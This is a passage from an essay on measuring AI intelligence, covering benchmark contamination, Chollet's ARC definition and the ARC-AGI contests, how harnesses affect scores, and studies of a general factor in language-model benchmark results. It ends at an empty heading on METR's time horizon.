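Pupils can cram for an intelligence test, but AI developers can prepare more extensively, by training a system toward a benchmark for months. Nguyen counts this partly as a strength, because a fixed target lets researchers keep the techniques that work and discard the rest. But he also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that people learn to exploit a measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select methods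 that suit it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of tuning "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from "benchleaking", in which test questions get into the training data. Developers can search that data for copies, but a search for matching strings of words misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a small model to the level of GPT-4.

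Researchers can deliberately contaminate an AI system by training it on test questions to measure the effect, which they could hardly do with a pupil's education. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with copies of one small model. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete benchmarks, repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean copy. It solved only 40% of the problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, although it had trained on all of them. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, higher than the contaminated copy.

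Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often look for contamination by testing models on new questions. A lower score on these questions does not prove contamination. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15%. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new photographs, and little of it to overfitting to the old ones.

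In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a study that could separate these explanations. A language model turned each mathematics problem into a small program that held a template for the wording, generated new values and computed the answer. If Alice has five apples and gives two to Bob in the original problem, the program can produce another subtraction problem with different names and numbers. Each program had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem, and experts approved all the new competition problems. Sixteen models then answered every question five times.

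| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Original | Fresh version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | hard, less widely used | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | hard, widely circulated | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | hard, in circulation for longer | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME contests. If rewriting had made hard problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have dropped as well. Scores also dropped about twice as much on the 2024 contest as on the 2025 one when two other models wrote the programs. Familiarity with the published problems is therefore the best explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because each contest has only 30 problems and the study's margins of error cover only differences between models. Cheng and colleagues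 add that only the training data could confirm contamination.

The drop also changed the order of the models, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions are the most trustworthy part of an ageing benchmark, because easy ones are more likely to appear in training data. The AIME results suggest an exception for famous contests. Models can solve grade-school problems whether or not they have seen them, so having seen a problem matters most when they could not otherwise solve it.

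*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for the leaked questions themselves by testing four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers.

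A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it together with the reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80.1% of GSM8K and 6.9% of MMLU. Its HumanEval output included the benchmark's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and less than 0.1% of MMLU.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. The copied questions are hard to explain unless ERNIE had been exposed to the test, but the rescoring is too harsh. It gives ERNIE 17% on GSM8K, as if the model could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. Fresh questions would give a fairer estimate of its ability.

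Prior exposure to a benchmark's problems can also help a model pass when the marking is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects, in which a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released it in 2024 and had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

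In one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. A programmer who solved the problem as described but did not know about the parameter could have failed the tests. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later reported that the pass rate of leading models on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming, training toward the test or both could produce such a rise, and the score alone does not show which did.

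### What the scores predict

Defenders of IQ tests can point to studies in which IQ predicts health, longevity, education and success at work, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite even though they are critical of the tests. Some of the link with education may be self-fulfilling where schools used the scores to place children. Still, a test that predicts such outcomes is useful whatever it measures, like the employer's test with wooden blocks.

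METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked whether SWE-bench Verified predicts something comparable. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. After METR allowed for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the share they would accept was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

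So a score of 60% does not mean that a system can solve 60% of real software problems. The score is still useful evidence, because maintainers also accepted more work from newer models than from older ones, though acceptance may have risen more slowly than the scores. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest of the five models dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

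Even a perfect match between METR's test and real work would be weaker evidence than there is for IQ. METR compared a test of fixing software with the actual work of fixing software, whereas people's scores on vocabulary questions and puzzles predict how long they live. The equivalent for AI would be an MMLU score that predicted, across many systems, how useful each was in a hospital or an office. Researchers could collect such evidence much faster than psychologists did, because they can give twenty systems the same job and repeat it the next day. But if a study took a year, many of its systems would be out of date by the time the results appeared.

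## 2019 to 2026: ARC, a test built from a definition

A high benchmark score can come from quick learning or from long preparation, and the score alone does not show which. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition of intelligence on this difference. Chollet argued that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by using unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's skill at chess is an example.

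Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. Under this definition, skill is only the product of intelligence. The definition is close to what Cattell called fluid ability.

### The formula

Chollet's formula scores a system over a chosen range of tasks:

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

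- *T* is a task, and Avg takes the average over all tasks in the range.
- *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value that someone places on reaching it.
- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training on the task, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that learns a task only half the time loses credit.
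- *GD* is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that solves the task, and ask how much of its information is still missing if you already have the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. The missing share, from 0 to 1, is GD.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution's information that the system contains before training.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing again accumulates more of it than a fast one.

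Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at one task, and that the value and skill terms are both 1.

| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Prepared in advance | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An ordinary test would give all three systems the same score. Preparation lowers the last system's result in two ways, by raising P and by leaving it less to generalise.

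Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar term. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concluded that the simplest rule that fits past data often works poorly on future data, whereas universal intelligence relied on a preference for simplicity.

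Like universal intelligence, this formula depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people and said that other definitions could be valid. He wanted his to be a useful guide for building tests.

### ARC puzzles and core knowledge

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet tried to restrict his test to knowledge that people probably have from birth. He took the list from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which describes four sets of built-in assumptions:

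- *Objects* hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact.
- *Agents* are objects that have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- *Small numbers* can be compared, added and subtracted.
- *Space* has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. ARC has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. The test taker then gets a new grid and has to construct the matching output, including its height and width. One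 wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts.

The score is the share of puzzles solved. It includes none of the terms that distinguish Chollet's definition of intelligence from a definition of skill. ARC lists the priors it assumes and fixes the number of examples in each puzzle, but it does not measure what a system already contains or count what it trained on beforehand. Chollet put "Generalization is not quantified" first in his list of the test's weaknesses. The score would still rank test takers by efficiency if they all arrived with similar priors and experience, which may be roughly true of people but is not true of AI systems.

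The human standard was also loose. At least one member of a group of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a later study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. "Humans can solve ARC" therefore describes small groups, and an average person would not score 100%.

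### How solvers beat the first two versions

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | contest winner | about 20% |
| late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | contest winner (NVARC) | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | contest winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% |

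The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, which means much of the relevant knowledge came from the programmers. Language models made little progress between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly contest. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the first contest. The main advance was test-time training, which adjusts a model using the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. Learning from so few examples counts toward intelligence under Chollet's theory.

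OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, outscored the contest entries that December. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training puzzles, which Chollet's design allowed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) counts this as a success for the test, because ARC-AGI-1 registered the arrival of reasoning models that later proved useful for programming. That is some evidence of validity, but only from one case. In 2019 Chollet asked for a statistical link between test scores and performance on real tasks, and conceded that ARC did not yet have one. He also compared his hopes for ARC with Newell's hopes for chess, and warned that his own could turn out just as wrong.

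ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won that year's contest with a score of 24%, at about 20 cents per puzzle.

A year later, teams beat the second version too. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in the results published on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen came first on the secret puzzles with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, the target given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already announced that this would be the version's last contest.

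*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of a language model each wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another step inspected the solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It resembles the solver that Chollet sketched in 2019, which would also generate candidate programs and keep the promising ones. Chollet, however, expected researchers to write a special language for the puzzles first, while Frieder started from a general model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware.

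### Does practice on synthetic puzzles count?

The NVARC team combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic data, in this case generated puzzles. In 2019 Chollet had written that a good test should avoid tasks for which people can produce new data at will, and he believed that ARC's handmade puzzles met this condition. They stopped meeting it once language models could generate new puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. Millions of puzzles can cover the possible rules so densely that the model needs to adapt very little during the test.

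The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much practice it had, because it could have learned the code from public puzzles and discussions of them.

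Under Chollet's definition, a high score after such practice is still skill, but it is weaker evidence of intelligence. The practice counts in the formula's denominator, as priors if it came before the test or as experience if it is treated as part of the learning. It also reduces the generalisation difficulty. The size of the penalty depends on how relevant the practice was, because knowledge that does not help with the task barely changes the result. A million puzzles that teach a model to rotate and count shapes would lower its measured intelligence less than a few thousand that happen to include the rules on the test.

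The same objection applies to people, though less strongly. An adult taking ARC has years of experience with diagrams, board games and probably video games. This experience goes beyond the core knowledge that the puzzles are supposed to require.

Some researchers have tried to limit the advantage directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on ARC's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and deliberately ignored solvers that rely on masses of synthetic data. The model reached 44% on the public evaluation set of the first version, but only 7% on the second. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The third-placed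 team in 2025 had scored 12.6% on the secret puzzles at about 20 cents each. The puzzle sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but systems with similar scores can clearly differ several thousandfold in cost. They can also differ in priors, since Case and Danger's detectors contain knowledge that a person wrote down.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested a more direct measure of intelligence, in which the test taker would interact with a task and be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

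The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level without having seen it before.

Both leading entries in a preview contest had explored large numbers of moves in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. The scoring rule discourages this by comparing the number of actions with a human baseline:

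S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI system used to complete a level. The people who completed the level are ranked from fewest actions to most, and *h* is the number used by the person at or just after the middle. With four or five people, this is the third best. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

Suppose level 3 of a five-level game has a baseline of 20 actions and a system needs 25. Its score for the level is (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. If it needs 40 actions, the score is 25%, and if it needs 100, the score is 4%. Later levels count for more. Level 3 has a weight of 3/15, so a score of 64% adds 12.8 points to the score for the game. A system that completes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it uses. The final score is the average over all games.

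A score of 25% may therefore mean that a system finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, or that it finished only a few levels, but efficiently. A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions on first contact, which is much closer to the *E* in Chollet's formula than what its predecessors measured. It still does not measure priors or generalisation difficulty. Developers could reduce the number of actions a model needs by training it on thousands of similar games. The designers tried to limit this by making the secret games harder than the public ones and giving them different mechanics, but they cannot inspect companies' training data.

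### Which score measures the model?

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed their failures to recurring faults in reasoning. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

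These runs deliberately used a plain harness. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, keeps and can do during a test. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the ingenuity of people who write software for it. It had evidence that the two are easy to confuse. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

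With a specially designed harness, models nevertheless scored about 99% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues left the models themselves unchanged but had them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The researchers also reran games with scores below 80 using another model or setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the secret ones, so the 99% is not comparable with the 7.8% scored on the secret games.

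OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised a different objection in July. After each move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and short notes. Once the record grew too long, the oldest part disappeared as well. OpenAI changed two settings:

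- *Retained reasoning* kept the model's earlier thoughts available.
- *Compaction* replaced an overlong history with a summary.

The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its models are trained to work this way and that its products use the same settings. According to OpenAI, much of what looked like poor reasoning was memory loss caused by the test.

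In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness on the semi-private games, a hidden set it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which by then let a model carry forward notes it selected. With a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between steps and compacts long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

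Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to how people used the higher score. With the adapter and no extra reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison uses Astra's 62.7% from that same harness, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

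ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness. If each company supplies its own software, a difference between two scores may come from the software, and outsiders cannot easily inspect the preserved reasoning. The foundation also holds that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help to approach a new task.

That argument is convincing against a harness with instructions for playing the games, but much less so against the adapter, which returns the model's own reasoning to it. A person who forgot every plan after each move and could consult only brief notes would also play badly. Chollet's formalism supports OpenAI here, because it defines an intelligent system as including its internal state and the procedure that updates that state after feedback, so deleting the reasoning changes the system under test. The adapter score is the better measure of what Astra can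 do, and the standard score shows how well it performs with restricted memory. Neither score measures how much relevant practice Astra had before the test.

Perception may also affect the result. People see a coloured picture, while the models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation replies that the text format cannot be the obstacle, because a suitable harness lets a model solve some games with the same input. But the format may still make the games harder for models, even if they can overcome it.

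Faisal gives the scores as they stood in early December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra leads Argon by more than 20 points with the standard harness. The gap is 2.5 points with adapters, and the benchmark is then close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too near the maximum to separate systems. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware, with 72.56%. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code as it played.

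The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. AI systems will probably score low at first again, partly because of how the designers choose tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen this way help reveal what current systems lack, but they exaggerate the overall gap between people and machines because they leave out the many tasks that machines already do well.

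## 2023 to 2026: the search for a general factor in AI scores

ARC's designers choose tasks that current models fail. Other researchers use existing scores to study whether language models that do well on one test also do well on others, a question Spearman asked about schoolboys in 1904. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Most larger studies since then have found a single factor.

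### One factor in hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish test results. Many of the 3,862 models they found were near copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed the closest copies, then dropped models of the same size with similar names, leaving 591. Looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

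They chose 12 tests and sorted them into four broad abilities from the tradition of Cattell and Carroll: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, and according to Krakauer, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in people. Reading and specialised knowledge formed one smaller factor rather than two. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, scored higher on the general factor, though the benefit shrank as models grew.

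"General" here describes how strongly models' scores on different tests correlate, not how high the scores are. A group of weak models can have a strong general factor if the ones that do better at law also do better at arithmetic. When AI companies speak of artificial general intelligence, they usually mean a level of ability.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding whether it was intelligence. Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined a system's intelligence as its capacity to complete novel tasks, and argued that language models may only show achievement, meaning what they have already learned. Krakauer takes Ilić and Gignac's study to show achievement, close to Cattell's crystallised ability, but they left the question open.

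"Achievement" is the safer word because the tests of fluid reasoning did not present very novel problems. They included GSM8K, whose problems circulate online with their answers, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model trained on many descriptions of dogs and baths can choose this answer without solving an unfamiliar problem.

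### The same factor, and tests that partly escape it

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with newer benchmarks. They used scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and built a new one, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people:

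- *Raven's matrices.* Eight figures form a three-by-three pattern with one gap, and the test taker has to work out what belongs there.
- *Spatial working memory.* The test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box that cannot contain one.
- *Wisconsin card sorting.* The test taker matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and has to notice when the rule changes.

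Across the ten models tested, overall results on these tests correlated 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Those scores correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but only six models had both. The general factor may therefore leave out much of visual reasoning, which psychologists regard as close to the core of *g* in people.

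People and models also had different weaknesses. People solved about 81% of the picture matrices and 44% of a text version, while the models generally did better with text. In the box search, people had trouble remembering where they had looked. The models had a full record of their moves but still made mistakes using it when the boxes appeared as a picture. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description of the same information.

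For eight of the ten models, the hardest conditions for people were not the hardest for the model. The human groups were small, with nine to eleven people in most conditions, but this is the pattern one would expect if measurement invariance fails. A model and a person with the same score on the box search may have reached it through different strengths.

### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

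Krakauer followed the general factor over time. Nineteen models had results on all five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of the variation. This doesn't mean that the factor is stronger than in the other studies, which reported 66% and 75%, because principal components usually give a larger share than factor analysis and the samples differ greatly.

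Krakauer then left out GPQA and analysed each period separately.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| from September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period covers the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Krakauer proposes that companies first improved their models at everything by making them larger, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, but the figure of 64% rests on four models. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, four models would typically give a first component of about 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

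The fall also disappears in a larger sample. When Krakauer started with the early models and added the others one by one, the share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. Saturation could explain some of the difference between periods. When most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, small errors account for more of the differences between their scores, so the benchmark correlates less with others even if the models have not specialised.

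Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this pattern, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities. All five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five such quantities have an average correlation of about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. They included MATH with GPQA and GSM8K with HumanEval, which hints at a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

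### How unrelated abilities can produce a strong factor

A strong factor can appear even when no ability helps with any other. Suppose that scores on a law benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark are unrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, and that both have a standard deviation of 10 within each generation. The average on both benchmarks rises from 40 in the first generation to 80 in the second because companies used more data and computing power.

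Now put the two generations together. Each generation's average lies 20 points from the overall average on both benchmarks. This adds 20² = 400 to the variance of each benchmark and 400 to their covariance, the part of the variation that they share. The differences within a generation add 10² = 100 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore

r = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

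With five benchmarks of this kind, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 84% of the variance. Yet among models of the same generation, a model's law score would not help predict its arithmetic score.

Release date does not fully explain the correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. But models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and cost, and subtracting a time trend does not remove those differences.

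Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in data from another public leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and these abilities produce the scores with some error. The dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. This statistical model also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an existing method based on model size and principal components.

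Thomson's theory of bonds suggests another explanation. In a language model, the bonds might be facts, habits of wording and small procedures learned from text. A law question and an arithmetic question both require the model to read English, follow instructions and give its answer in the expected form. Most companies also train on overlapping collections of web text. Models that learn different amounts from this shared text will tend to rank similarly in every subject it covers, even without any central ability.

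The case for a real shared ability is still good. Most language models have the same basic design and start by learning the same task, predicting the next piece of text, so they are more likely to share a mechanism than unrelated programs are. Size could also be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation, if larger networks are better at finding patterns of every kind.

Researchers cannot decide between these accounts from correlations alone, as Thomson showed for people. With AI systems, they can also run experiments, such as training one copy of a model further on mathematics, leaving another alone, and checking whether the first also improves at law. A broad improvement would favour a common ability over Thomson's bonds.

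### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Engineers can use a single dimension without settling what it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models over many years, although most benchmarks saturate within a few. They therefore stitched benchmarks together. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the two sets of results can place all three models on one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

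score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

- *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability.
- *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *α<sub>b</sub>* is the slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. It is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.
- *σ* is the S-shaped curve from the formula that Truong and colleagues examined for single questions.

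This method uses whole benchmarks in place of questions and adds a slope. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The data do not fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is

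σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.60</sup>) = 0.83

or 83%. OpenAI had reported 87.5%. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the prediction is 93%. The formula works less well for very weak models, because it lets scores fall towards zero, while someone who guesses on WinoGrande's two options gets half of them right.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Its values have meaning only through the benchmark scores they predict. For example, one version of GPT-5 mini has an index of about 142, and Epoch AI lists it with 78% on a mock AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. Anthropic also uses a capability index, alongside its models' loss on unseen text.

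The index predicts model performance well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the differences between models on average. It also explained 85% of the differences on a separate measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, compared with 62% for the median benchmark.

Training toward famous tests does not seem to be the main explanation for the index. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks on which companies publish their results and from recent benchmarks on which they don't. The first set of estimates was 0.12 units higher, less than three months' progress, and chance could explain the difference. This modestly supports a shared ability, since the models had also improved on tests that companies had little reason to target. But the comparison used 19 benchmarks and could easily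 have missed a moderate effect.

A single score still leaves out differences between companies' models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Adding people to the scale would make the problem worse. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and can do little better than guess on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single ranking cannot order people and these models correctly on both tests.

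The choice of benchmarks also determines what the index means. Ho and colleagues note that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They add that splitting a benchmark in two and entering the halves separately would make it count about twice as much, without any model answering a new question. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which help users who know which of the two matters to them.

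### METR's time horizon

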